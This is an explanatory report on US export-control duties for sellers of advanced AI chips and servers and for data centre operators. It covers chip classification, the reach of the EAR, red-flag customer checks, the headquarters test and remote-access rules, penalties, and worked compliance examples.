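# Export-control duties for sellers of AI hardware and data centre operators: customer checks, licences and penalties

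## Controlled chips, the servers that contain them and the reach of US law

Export controls are laws that require a company to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain places or people, or for certain uses. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and to the servers that contain those chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules, which are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A company that ships without a required licence risks fines, and its staff risk prison.

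The controls are aimed chiefly at China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that began them, cites China's defence modernisation and its strategy of "military-civil fusion", which puts civilian technology to military use. But few AI servers go straight from an American factory to their users. Most change hands several times, often in Asia, and each time a server can be diverted, meaning that it ends up with a user or in a place other than the one on the paperwork. US law tries to prevent diversion by attaching duties to the hardware itself, wherever it goes and whoever holds it.

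### The companies that handle a server

Nvidia, the largest US designer of AI chips, does not manufacture its H100 chip. A foundry in Taiwan makes the silicon, and a packaging company (an "OSAT" in the regulations, for outsourced semiconductor assembly and test) may mount and test it. A server maker then puts eight finished chips on a board, adds ordinary processors, memory, networking and cooling, and sells the server directly or through a distributor.

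The buyer may run its own data centre or rent space and power from a colocation operator, a data centre company whose customers own the servers it houses. In both cases, the server's owner often does not need all the computing power itself and rents it out. The company renting it runs its AI models over a network and never touches the hardware. Lawyers call this remote access, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as using chips in another company's data centre without receiving any goods, software or technology.

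Each company in the supply chain usually knows whom it deals with directly and little about anyone else. Nvidia knows the server makers it supplies. The distributor knows who placed the order, who paid and where the shipment went. A colocation operator can count the racks and measure the electricity, but it cannot normally log in to its customers' machines. Only the server's owner has account and billing records for the people who rent it, and even those may identify just an intermediary that resells the computing time.

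Companies near the start of the chain must therefore obtain information about those near its end. Under a BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 (the "November 2026 rule"), a chip seller must collect the checks a foreign data centre makes on its own customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) sums this up as a duty to know the customer's customers. WilmerHale adds that even an acceptable renter may use the chips to train AI models for a company that is not acceptable.

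### How to classify a chip

BIS keeps a list of sensitive goods, the Commerce Control List, and gives each entry an export control classification number (ECCN) that determines which rules apply. Advanced AI chips come under ECCN 3A090, and a "controlled chip" here means a chip above the performance limits in that entry.

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP). The formula, which BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out in full, is:

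TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

The result covers all processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of these operations. The 2 is there because data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers in bits. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from appearing faster or slower merely because its designer chose a different number format.

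National Law Review gives the H100 a TPP of 15,832. That corresponds to a peak of 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 8-bit numbers (2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832). On 16-bit numbers the chip runs at about half the speed, and the TPP is the same. The calculation uses the rate for "dense" operations. Manufacturers' data sheets often list a rate twice as high, which assumes that many of the numbers are zero.

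The second measure is performance density, roughly the TPP per square millimetre of chip. The two combine as follows.

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

The H100 has more than three times the TPP that is enough on its own to put a chip in 3A090.a, so its density does not matter. For chips with a TPP below that threshold, the classification depends on density. A data centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 falls under 3A090.a at a density of 6, under 3A090.b at a density of 4, and under neither at a density of 2.

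Newer products are much further over the line. National Law Review puts Nvidia's B200 at about 36,000 TPP, its B300 at 54,000 and AMD's MI325X at 20,919. The name on the box makes no difference: the entry covers graphics processors, tensor processors, programmable chips and custom designs alike. There is one important exclusion. A chip below 4,800 TPP stays outside 3A090.a and 3A090.b if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres, which spares many chips for games and desktop computers. (A further paragraph, 3A090.c, deals with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip.)

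A foundry makes chips to a designer's order and may not know what they will do, so BIS applies a presumption. A foundry or packaging company that ships a logic chip made with advanced production methods must treat it as a 3A090.a data centre chip unless it can show otherwise, for instance with a data sheet from a BIS-approved designer. The November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to rebut that presumption for designers in certain countries.

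### Why a server with a controlled chip is itself controlled

Export controls still apply when a controlled chip is built into a larger machine. Under ECCN 4A090, BIS controls computers and boards that contain chips above the 3A090 limits. "Controlled server" here means any such computer or board.

A server that contains a controlled chip may also fall under another entry with different licence requirements, such as one for encryption equipment if it has encryption functions. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote 3A090 and, to deal with this overlap, added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine other ECCNs, including 5A002.z and 5A992.z for encryption products. A machine that belongs in one of those entries for another reason but contains a controlled chip is classified under the ".z" paragraph, where the AI chip rules apply.

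All these classifications depend on the chip inside. If a chip is excluded from 3A090 because it is not meant for data centres, that chip does not bring a computer containing it under 4A090 or a ".z" paragraph. A distributor classifying a server must therefore find out exactly which accelerator is in it. The server's model name may not be enough, since one chassis can often take any of several chips.

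The eight chips in the H100 server have a combined, or "aggregate", TPP of 126,656, and the 72 B200 chips in a single Nvidia rack have an aggregate TPP of about 2.6 million.

### How the EAR reach goods made outside the United States

The H100 comes from a Taiwanese factory, and the server around it may come from another. Both can still be "subject to the EAR", the phrase for anything within BIS's jurisdiction. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists the ways an item gets there:

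- it is in the United States, even if only passing through;
- it is of US origin, wherever it now is;
- it is foreign-made but contains more than a minimal ("de minimis") share of controlled US-origin content;
- it is foreign-made, but US technology, software or production equipment played a specified part in making it.

The minimal share is 25% of the product's value for most destinations and 10% for a small group of countries under the strictest embargoes. If a foreign server costs $300,000 and contains $200,000 worth of controlled US-origin parts, those parts make up two thirds of its value. That is more than either limit, so the server is subject to the EAR.

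The last item on the list, the foreign direct product rule, matters most for AI hardware. It can cover a product with no American parts, as Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains. A "direct product" is the immediate product of using a given technology or piece of software. BIS has written several such rules for different goods and countries, and the one for advanced computing has two tests.

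First, the product must be a controlled chip, a controlled server or certain related technology, and it must be linked to US technology in one of two ways. The manufacturer may have used listed technology or software that is subject to the EAR. Alternatively, the product may come from a foreign plant that is a direct product of listed US-origin technology, or that has a major piece of equipment that is. A chip from a factory that depends on such equipment can qualify even if the chip's designer is not American.

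Second, there must be knowledge that the product is going to a destination the rule covers. Since 2025 the rule has covered every location worldwide, so this test now excludes almost no shipments.

A foreign-made 3A090 chip that is subject to the EAR remains so when it is built into a foreign-made board or server, according to National Law Review's (2026) summary of the November 2026 rule. The rule also bars companies from relying on the minimal-content allowance for US-origin chips when they know of a data centre use that the rule restricts.

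A company dealing in items subject to the EAR has to check whether it needs a licence, which depends on the ECCN, the destination, the other parties and the use. Several of the rules apply to any company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (BIS's Country Group D:5, which includes China). In this report, "restricted-country company" means any such company, even if the office that places the order is elsewhere, for example in Kuala Lumpur.

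### Export, reexport and in-country transfer

BIS regulates three kinds of movement.

An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. Goods that pass through another country, such as Singapore, on the way to their final destination count as an export to that destination.

A reexport is a shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another.

An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, even if the server does not move. According to WilmerHale, BIS states in the November 2026 rule that a change from a permitted to a prohibited use counts as such a transfer and needs authorisation.

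### Example: one hundred servers in Malaysia

A Singaporean distributor buys 100 servers containing H100 chips from a maker in Taiwan and sells them to a Malaysian company, which installs them in a colocation operator's building near Kuala Lumpur. No American company signs a contract or receives a payment in either sale.

The delivery from Taiwan to Singapore and the onward sale to Malaysia are both reexports. A sale by the Malaysian company to another company in Malaysia would be an in-country transfer. Each step would now generally need a BIS licence, because the November 2026 rule requires one for controlled chips and servers going to or within Singapore and Malaysia. The main exclusion is for recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States.

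Suppose the Malaysian company had its licence and kept the servers, but a year later rents all of them to a restricted-country company. The 800 chips have an aggregate TPP of about 12.7 million, just above the 12 million at which the November 2026 rule restricts remote use. Under BIS's interpretation, the rental is a transfer even though nothing has been sold or moved across a border.

The duty falls on whoever possesses or is responsible for the hardware. WilmerHale says this can include a data centre operator that had no part in importing it, though the firm questions whether Congress has given BIS the power to regulate computing services in this way.

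Under the EAR, a company that complies with foreign law, such as Malaysia's or Singapore's, must still comply with US law, and a BIS licence does not excuse a breach of foreign law. A distributor may therefore need both a US and a foreign permit for one shipment. BIS's reach is more limited in practice than in law. It may investigate abroad, ask for information and inspect goods after delivery, but its officials are to act consistently with the host country's laws as far as possible.

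### What counts as knowledge

Many of these duties depend on what a company knew at the time of the transaction. The EAR define "knowledge" more broadly than everyday speech does. It includes certainty that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur and, in the words of BIS, "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". "Reason to know" and "reason to believe" have the same meaning as "knowledge".

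Investigators can infer that awareness from conscious disregard of known facts or from wilful avoidance of facts. An example of disregard is a sales manager who reads an email naming a Beijing company as the real user and books the order for the Malaysian buyer anyway. A manager who tells staff not to ask who will use the servers, for fear of the answer, is wilfully avoiding the facts. It does not help either manager to say that nobody confirmed the final destination.

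Under the definition, a mere possibility of diversion is not a high probability, since otherwise no one could sell servers in Southeast Asia. A distributor that asked sensible questions, received consistent answers and had no sign that they were false would normally lack knowledge, even if the buyer had lied. Sensible questions are harder to define, and the standard has become stricter. Under the November 2026 rule, a seller is presumed to have knowledge if a foreign data centre fails to supply enough information about its customers, unless the seller resolves the matter before going ahead.

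Some licence requirements apply regardless of what the seller knows. The requirement for Malaysia and Singapore in the example above depends on the item and the destination. A distributor that ships there without a licence cannot defend itself by saying it thought the buyer was respectable.

### How the rules developed, 2022 to 2026

BIS released the first controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them and items for supercomputers in China. A year later the bureau lowered the performance limits and extended the licence requirements to other countries, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It made these changes because it had seen Chinese companies use third countries to obtain or gain access to restricted items, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing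 Equipment* (2023). The 2023 rules also restricted sales in third countries to companies headquartered in China. National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of advanced US chips, as data centres there rented computing power to Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the hardware.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published a far wider scheme, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with different treatment for different tiers of countries and a programme of approved data centres. It also created a control on model weights, the numbers that encode a trained AI model. Orders totalling up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or roughly 1,700 H100s, would have been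 exempt. Industry and several US partners objected. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but it did not remove the text. BIS's copy of the regulations still contained the provision on foreign-made model weights in August 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies were unsure in the meantime which parts of the rule still applied, since some parts restated older BIS guidance.

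The November 2026 rule ended that uncertainty by formally rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. It removed the country tiers, the model-weights control, the approval programme for data centres and the exemption for small orders. BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, along with a licence exception for companies that manufacture advanced chips and servers. Narrower licence requirements replaced the worldwide one. Some apply to the countries on BIS's restricted lists and to five more that it considers prone to diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Another applies worldwide to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to restricted-country companies.

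## US guidance on checking customers: the warning signs of May 2025 and the headquarters test

Because many duties depend on what a seller knew, BIS has published two sets of guidance on what should make a seller suspicious. *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, an annex to the regulations that dates from 1996, applies to all controlled goods. On 13 May 2025 BIS added a list of warning signs for AI hardware, the *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), and a policy statement on cloud companies.

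### How a seller deals with a red flag

A red flag is a sign that an item may be put to a prohibited use or end up in a prohibited place. The annex gives examples: a small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers, a buyer offers cash for a very expensive machine, or a customer turns down routine installation.

A seller that sees no red flag may generally rely on what the customer tells it and, unless a specific rule says otherwise, has no duty to verify those statements. Once a red flag appears, the seller must ask about the end use, the end user and the country of final destination, and then reconsider all the information it has. If the answers explain the red flag, the sale can go ahead. Otherwise, the seller should either drop the sale or send the facts to BIS, normally as a licence application, and wait for a decision.

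An employee's knowledge can count as the company's, so BIS expects companies to have a procedure for passing doubts from sales staff to senior managers. It may regard the lack of one as "self-blinding", its term for deliberately avoiding bad news, and self-blinding usually makes a penalty heavier.

Some of the red flags BIS has added to the annex are relevant to server sales. One is an order from a distributor when nobody can say who the final user will be. Another is a new customer that shares senior managers with a company on the Entity List, the BIS list of parties that may not receive items subject to the EAR without a licence.

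### The red flags and checks for AI hardware

The May 2025 guidance contains eleven red flags and seven recommended checks. It covers chips in 3A090.a, the more powerful group of controlled chips, and the servers that contain them. BIS recommends the checks for new customers and for cloud providers, especially outside Country Group A:1, which is made up mostly of US allies. The table groups the red flags by the problem they may reveal.

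| Possible problem | Red flags | What BIS recommends checking |
|---|---|---|
| The customer has no history | It bought no such hardware before October 2022, or its purchases rose sharply afterwards. It has little or no online presence, or its English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language. | Date of incorporation, business licence, and whether the order suits its line of business |
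| The address does not fit | The customer gives only a home address for a quantity too large for personal use. The "end user" is at a law office, virtual office or shipping company. The consignee is a freight forwarder, mail centre or similar business. The address matches or resembles that of a party on a US restricted list. | Addresses for delivery and installation, and the name and address of the end user |
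| The owner or destination may be restricted | The installation address is unknown. The seller cannot find out where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The purchaser is in a country for which the hardware needs a licence. | Ownership structure, and the headquarters of the customer, the end user and their ultimate parents |
| The site cannot run the order | The data centre does not or cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space. | A written statement from the data centre, ideally backed by a visit or an independent audit |
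| Someone else will use the computing power | A cloud provider does not or cannot confirm that its users have their headquarters outside China. | A written statement about whom it trains models for, and the size of the data centre |

BIS chose October 2022 because its first AI chip controls date from that month. A company that started buying only after that may be filling orders that Chinese companies can no longer place themselves. This is weak evidence on its own, because demand for AI hardware has grown everywhere since then and many legitimate cloud companies are young.

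Power and cooling are better evidence because a buyer cannot easily fake them. If a building cannot power all the servers in an order, some of them are probably going elsewhere. BIS advises sellers to get a written statement from the data centre that the end user is authorised to operate there and that the site can run the type of server ordered.

BIS recommends extra scrutiny of data centres of 10 megawatts or more, since they can give outsiders access to enough chips to train AI models. A seller should therefore ask the operator of a large site who will rent the servers. If the site is small, the seller should instead ask whether the servers will stay there.

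### Cloud providers that train models for restricted-country companies

BIS calls renting out computing power "infrastructure as a service". According to WilmerHale, BIS used to advise that this service was not subject to the EAR because the provider sends no goods, software or technology to the user. The *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) updated this advice for companies that train AI models. Training here means feeding a model large amounts of data and using optimisation algorithms to improve its results.

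BIS identified three activities that may need a licence:

- supplying controlled chips or servers to a cloud provider, knowing that it will use them to train models for restricted-country companies;
- changing the end use or end user of hardware that a provider already has, knowing that the new use will be such training;
- providing support or services as a "US person", knowing that they may assist such training. An American engineer employed by a foreign cloud company could fall under this heading.

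In all three cases, the party must also know that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. These "catch-all" controls depend on the suspected use of the goods. A distributor that supplies a data centre in Thailand, knowing that the centre will train a customer-service model for a Chinese retailer, does not need a licence under the policy statement alone.

The seller may still have to ask questions. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq (2025), the statement makes any such training a red flag, which the seller must resolve under the usual procedure. This is difficult with a general-purpose model, because the same model can answer customers' questions and analyse military reports.

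BIS also warned that it may put a foreign company on the Entity List for training models that could support these uses, even if the company has broken no US rule. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) compares this to a secondary sanction, which penalises foreign companies for business outside US jurisdiction. For a cloud provider that depends on US-designed chips, losing access to new hardware could cost more than a fine.

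### The legal force of the guidance

The May 2025 documents are not regulations and create no licence requirement. Selling to a new customer, or to a data centre that uses 12 megawatts, does not in itself require a licence. BIS presents its list of information to collect as best practice and tells companies that already use customer certifications to consider whether to add any of its suggestions.

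A seller that notices a listed red flag, ignores it and ships gives investigators evidence of knowledge. Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* (2025) argues further that the guidance documents themselves "confer" knowledge on exporters and can trigger licence requirements for items that would otherwise need no licence. This seems too strong as a general claim, because a distributor can learn from a published list which facts are suspicious but nothing about a particular buyer.

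Companies still have good reason to follow the guidance. Crowell & Moring warns that BIS could treat a failure to update internal policies as an aggravating factor in a later case. Being unable to determine where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters is also itself a red flag. Under the general guidance, a seller without red flags need not investigate, but a seller of AI servers that never asks about ownership would find it hard to argue that it saw none.

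### The headquarters test

Ownership matters because of a rule that BIS issued in October 2023 and applied from 17 November. Under section 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR, a seller needs a licence to supply controlled chips or servers for a restricted-country company, even if the company receives them in a third country. The rule therefore covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany or Malaysia as well as its head office in Beijing. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that the rule is meant to stop companies from obtaining controlled chips through their foreign subsidiaries and branches.

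The seller has to find out where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. For example, a company in Kuala Lumpur may belong to a holding company in Singapore, which belongs to a company in Hangzhou, China. A distributor needs a licence to sell to the Kuala Lumpur company because its ultimate parent is in China, but would miss this if it checked only the direct shareholder.

Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Cambodia and Burma as well as China among the countries covered, so a regional sales team cannot limit its checks to Chinese names.

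Such a licence has been hard to get. The February 2025 text of BIS's *§ 744.23 "Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment* set a presumption of denial for restricted-country companies, wherever they operate. But BIS reviewed applications case by case for controlled chips and servers below the level of a 3A090.a data centre chip.

### Why companies doubted that the test still applied

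In January 2025 BIS split the headquarters test between two sections of the EAR. The test stayed in section 744.23(a)(3) for the weaker controlled chips, those in 3A090.b, but for the stronger ones in 3A090.a the AI Diffusion Rule moved it to section 742.6, where it became part of a worldwide licence requirement. Because that requirement covers every buyer abroad, the relevant paragraph in eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, as it stood in June 2026, refers to "any destination worldwide" and does not mention headquarters.

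After the non-enforcement announcement of May 2025, companies had to work out which parts of section 742.6 still applied. If BIS was not enforcing any of the worldwide requirement, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence for a weaker chip but could buy an H100 without one.

BIS can hardly have intended that result, and some lawyers did not read the announcement that way. The analysis on Mondaq (2025) told companies at the time that the earlier controls were still in force, including those on companies anywhere with a Chinese parent. But CM Trade Law (2026), a blog by Crowell & Moring's trade lawyers, describes uncertainty about whether BIS had suspended the older test too. Mondaq (2026) refers to "industry-wide confusion" and the risk that companies had accidentally broken the rule.

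A year later, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, that it was still enforcing the headquarters test for the stronger chips. The test predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule had never covered sales to restricted-country companies.

BIS allowed genuine data centre operators that already had the hardware to go on using, storing and servicing it until further notice, if they otherwise complied with the EAR. It gave sellers no similar assurance about past deliveries but referred them to its voluntary self-disclosure procedure. Mondaq suggests the referral may signal closer enforcement.

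When BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, it described the headquarters test as existing law in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS now also reads "for an entity" to cover some data centres that rent chips to companies from restricted countries.

### Example: 500 servers for a new cloud company

In December 2026 a distributor in Singapore receives an order for 500 H100 servers from a cloud company in Johor, Malaysia. The company is 18 months old and has never bought AI hardware.

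Since the buyer is in Malaysia and says its owners are Malaysian, the distributor needs a BIS licence whatever else it learns. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), if the buyer had a US parent company, the distributor would not have needed a licence but would have had to file monthly reports. The distributor still has to check the customer, because it may not conceal or misstate important facts in a licence application. In a country without this licence requirement, the same checks would help it decide whether it needed a licence.

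**What the distributor asks**

It first tells the buyer that the servers are subject to the EAR. Following BIS's list, it then asks for:

- the company's full name, address, website and line of business, with a copy of its business licence;
- its owners up to the ultimate parent, and where the company and that parent have their headquarters;
- whether it will use the servers itself, keep them in stock, resell them (and to whom) or rent out their computing power;
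- the name and address of the end user, if that is another company;
- the addresses for delivery and installation;
- a statement that it is not giving restricted-country companies access to the chips for training AI models;
- a signed undertaking to comply with the EAR, to pass the same duties on to later buyers, and to keep the servers away from military-intelligence and weapons uses.

The data centre must confirm in writing that the cloud company may operate there and that the building can run the servers. The distributor also sends an engineer to inspect the site.

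A customer's answers should agree with each other. If each server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, an order for 500 servers needs 5 megawatts before cooling. A customer who has leased only 2 megawatts would have no power for at least 300 of them. BIS also mentions smaller inconsistencies, such as a telephone number from a different country than the supposed customer's.

The buyer's age is a harder problem, because the company cannot produce a purchasing record from before October 2022. The distributor can instead look for evidence that such a young company can pay for and use 500 servers, such as a bank loan, signed customer contracts or founders who have run data centres. BIS does not say how much evidence is enough.

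The order also has an aggregate TPP of about 63 million, more than five times the level at which the November 2026 rule restricts remote use. The distributor must therefore obtain the data centre's checks on its own customers as well.

**Which answers stop the sale**

| What the distributor learns | What it does |
|---|---|
| Malaysian founders own the company, a bank finances the purchase, the site has 8 megawatts available and the named customers are Malaysian businesses | Applies for the Malaysian licence and encloses the evidence |
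| The ultimate parent is in Shenzhen or Phnom Penh | Stops unless BIS grants a licence with that fact before it |
| The buyer refuses to name its ultimate parent | Stops, because the red flag remains unresolved |
| The servers are to go to a freight forwarder, and the buyer has not yet chosen a site | Stops until it has an installation address and a statement from the data centre |
| The site has only 2 megawatts | Stops unless the buyer can show where the remaining servers will run |
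| The buyer will rent out the servers but will not say where its users have their headquarters | Stops, because BIS would presume knowledge of a prohibited use |

The distributor should not solve any of these problems by asking for new papers that omit the awkward fact. It would still know what the first set contained when it applied for a licence or shipped.

**What it keeps on file**

Record-keeping is one of the steps that BIS sets out for exporters in section 732.5 of the EAR. For this order the file should contain:

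- the buyer's certification, with the signatory's name, title, telephone number, email address and the date;
- the business licence and the ownership documents;
- a list of the items with their ECCNs, and all delivery and installation addresses;
- the data centre's statement, its customer checks and the engineer's report;
- the licence application and BIS's reply;
- a note on each red flag, recording who looked into it, what they asked and why the answer satisfied them.

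The last item is not on BIS's list, but it may be the most useful one if the servers later disappear. Without that item, the distributor would struggle to show that it had noticed the buyer's age and investigated.

**After delivery**

If the cloud company asks for a repair a year later and the technician finds the servers at a different address, the distributor must find out how they got there before doing any work. The EAR prohibit anyone from selling, storing, financing or servicing an item when they know that someone has broken the rules in connection with it. BIS therefore lists uncertainty about an item's licence history as a red flag for repairs and upgrades as well as sales.

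### What if the reseller cannot verify the answers?

A distributor cannot force a foreign company to reveal its owners, and after delivery it usually cannot see who is using the servers. Smaller resellers may also lack the money for investigators and foreign company records.

Lawyers raised the ownership problem in 2025 over a separate BIS rule, later suspended, on companies owned by parties on the Entity List. Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Publishes Interim Final Rule Implementing 'Affiliate' Rule* (2025) notes that the US government's screening list does not show unlisted subsidiaries, so companies need private databases or outside help. BIS accepted that the rule might mean more work but replied that companies "should already be undertaking this analysis" to comply with US sanctions, according to Mondaq's *BIS Significantly Expands Restricted Parties Through A New "50 Percent" Rule*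 (2025). The headquarters test requires much the same tracing of owners, because searching the official list for a customer's name will not reveal its parent.

To address how hardware is used after the sale, the May 2025 guidance relies mostly on written assurances. The buyer promises to follow the EAR and to bind its own customers, and the data centre confirms what it can house, but a dishonest buyer can sign all of this. Site visits and independent audits are more reliable, but BIS only recommends them, and a visit before delivery cannot show where the servers will be a year later.

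BIS nevertheless expects resellers to make proper enquiries. A reseller that did so and was deceived still has a defence where the licence requirement depends on knowledge. In June 2026, after a settlement with the German manufacturer Bosch over sensors and software for Huawei, BIS's head of enforcement said that Bosch could have avoided the violations with "the increased vigilance BIS has repeatedly said it expects".

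The deceived seller's defence was weaker for a time because the headquarters test moved from section 744.23 to section 742.6. Section 744.23 applies when the seller has knowledge. The worldwide requirement in section 742.6, on which BIS relied in its guidance of 31 May 2026, did not depend on knowledge. On that wording, a distributor needed a licence for an H100 even if the buyer had deceived it about the buyer's parent company. Since the November 2026 rule, National Law Review has again discussed the test under section 744.23(a)(3), which suggests that knowledge matters again.

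## US penalties and the prosecutions of small resellers

A seller that breaks the EAR can face a civil case from BIS, a criminal case from the Justice Department, or both over a single shipment. BIS usually does not have to prove that the seller knew anything was wrong, but the Justice Department must prove a guilty state of mind. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind the EAR, provides for both kinds of case.

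### Civil penalties

Civil liability under the EAR is strict, so BIS can penalise a seller that ships a server without a required licence, even if the seller made an honest mistake. But where the rule itself requires knowledge, as section 744.23 does, a seller that lacked it has not committed a violation.

The maximum penalty for each violation is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to BIS's *Penalties*. The fixed sum normally rises with inflation every January. It did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown had stopped publication of the price data used for the adjustment, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026).

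The fixed sum rarely sets the limit for AI hardware. An H100 server costs roughly $280,000, so the limit for selling one is twice that, about $560,000. One shipment can also contain several violations, such as an unlicensed export and a false entry in the export filing.

ECRA lets BIS revoke a company's licences and bar it from exporting, as well as fine it. A BIS penalty rule quotes the relevant passage (eRulemaking Program copy).

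### Criminal penalties

A criminal conviction under ECRA requires wilfulness. In general, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, but they need not prove that the defendant knew which regulation it broke. This is a stricter requirement than "knowledge" in the EAR, which concerns facts such as the real destination. A sales manager who ignores clear signs that servers are going to Beijing has "knowledge" under the EAR. To convict the manager, prosecutors must also prove beyond reasonable doubt that the manager knew sending them there was illegal.

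The maximum is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation. Prosecutors usually add other offences:

| Offence | What it covers | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| ECRA violation, or conspiracy to commit one | Wilfully breaking the export rules, or agreeing to | 20 years |
| Smuggling | Knowingly sending goods out of the United States illegally, or handling them before such an export | 10 years |
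| General conspiracy | Agreeing to commit a federal crime and taking a step towards it | 5 years |
| False statement | Deliberately lying to the federal government about something that matters | 5 years |
| Money laundering | Among other things, bringing money into the country to finance certain crimes | 20 years |

Conspiracy charges allow prosecutors to act even when no server has left the country. Many of the lies in the AI hardware cases were told to suppliers rather than officials, but the EAR also prohibit misleading the government through another person. A buyer can therefore break the rule without writing to BIS if it gives a distributor a false end user and the distributor enters that name in an export filing.

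Courts can also order forfeiture, which lets the government keep the hardware and the proceeds. Fines are normally limited to $1 million, but the limit can rise to twice the gain from the crime.

### Denial orders

A denial order bars a person or company from taking part in any transaction subject to the EAR. It also bars other businesses from taking part in such export transactions with them. For a reseller that trades only in controlled hardware, the order could be worse than a fine.

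BIS can include a denial order in the outcome of a civil case. It also has two quicker routes:

- A temporary denial order stops a violation that is under way or about to happen. BIS can issue one without first hearing the company. It lasts up to 180 days and is renewable, for up to a year at a time if there is a pattern of violations.
- After a conviction for an export offence, or for smuggling, conspiracy or false statements, BIS can deny export privileges for up to 10 years from the date of conviction. It can also revoke any licence in which the convicted person has an interest.

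Distributors should therefore check buyers, freight forwarders and other parties against BIS's list of denied persons as well as the Entity List.

### How long a seller remains at risk

ECRA sets no time limit for bringing a case, so the general federal limits apply, which are five years from the violation for both civil penalties and criminal charges. If a distributor ships without a licence in December 2026, the government normally has until December 2031 to bring a case. A conspiracy can extend the period, because the five years start only when the conspiracy ends or with its last relevant act.

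The EAR also require companies to keep export records for five years. A distributor that discards the records of its customer checks sooner breaks this rule and loses the evidence that it made the checks.

### Self-disclosure and compliance programmes

A company that discovers its own violation can report it to BIS in a voluntary self-disclosure. To count as voluntary, the report must reach BIS before the government has learned substantially the same facts from another source. For a serious violation, the company sends a first notice promptly and then has 180 days to deliver a full account, with documents.

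BIS's penalty guidelines, which it revised in 2024, explain how this affects the fine. BIS first decides whether the case is "egregious". It looks mainly at whether the company acted wilfully or recklessly, what its managers knew, and how much harm the violation did to the aims of the controls. It then sets a base penalty:

| | Company disclosed it | BIS found out another way |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Up to half the transaction value | Up to the full transaction value |
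| Egregious | Up to half the legal maximum | Up to the legal maximum |

BIS then adjusts the base penalty. Prompt corrective action, exceptional cooperation and a good chance that BIS would have granted a licence count in the company's favour, while a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation counts against it.

A compliance programme can count for or against a company. BIS asks whether the programme suited the company's risks, whether staff followed it and whether it caught the problem, so a manual that nobody used helps little. The greatest benefit of a working programme may be that it finds violations, which the company can then disclose.

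Reporting to BIS does not rule out prosecution. Under a separate Justice Department policy, a company can often avoid a guilty plea if it reports possible crimes to prosecutors, cooperates fully and corrects the problem, though it has to give up its profits from the violation. A company that suspects an employee of acting wilfully should consider telling both BIS and the Justice Department.

Nor does a disclosure make the shipped servers lawful: the company still needs BIS's permission before it services or finances them.

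### Example: ten servers shipped without a licence

In December 2026 a distributor in Texas sells ten H100 servers to a Malaysian company for $300,000 each and sends them in one shipment. Its clerk uses an old country chart and does not notice that exporting them to Malaysia now requires a licence.

The transaction value is $3 million. Twice that is $6 million, which is more than $374,474, so the legal maximum for this violation is $6 million. The base penalty depends on what happened next:

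| Situation | Base penalty |
|---|---|
| An internal audit finds the mistake and the distributor reports it | Up to $1.5 million |
| A customs officer finds it first | Up to $3 million |
| Managers knew of the licence requirement and shipped anyway, but the distributor reports it | Up to $3 million |
| Managers knew, and BIS finds out another way | Up to $6 million |

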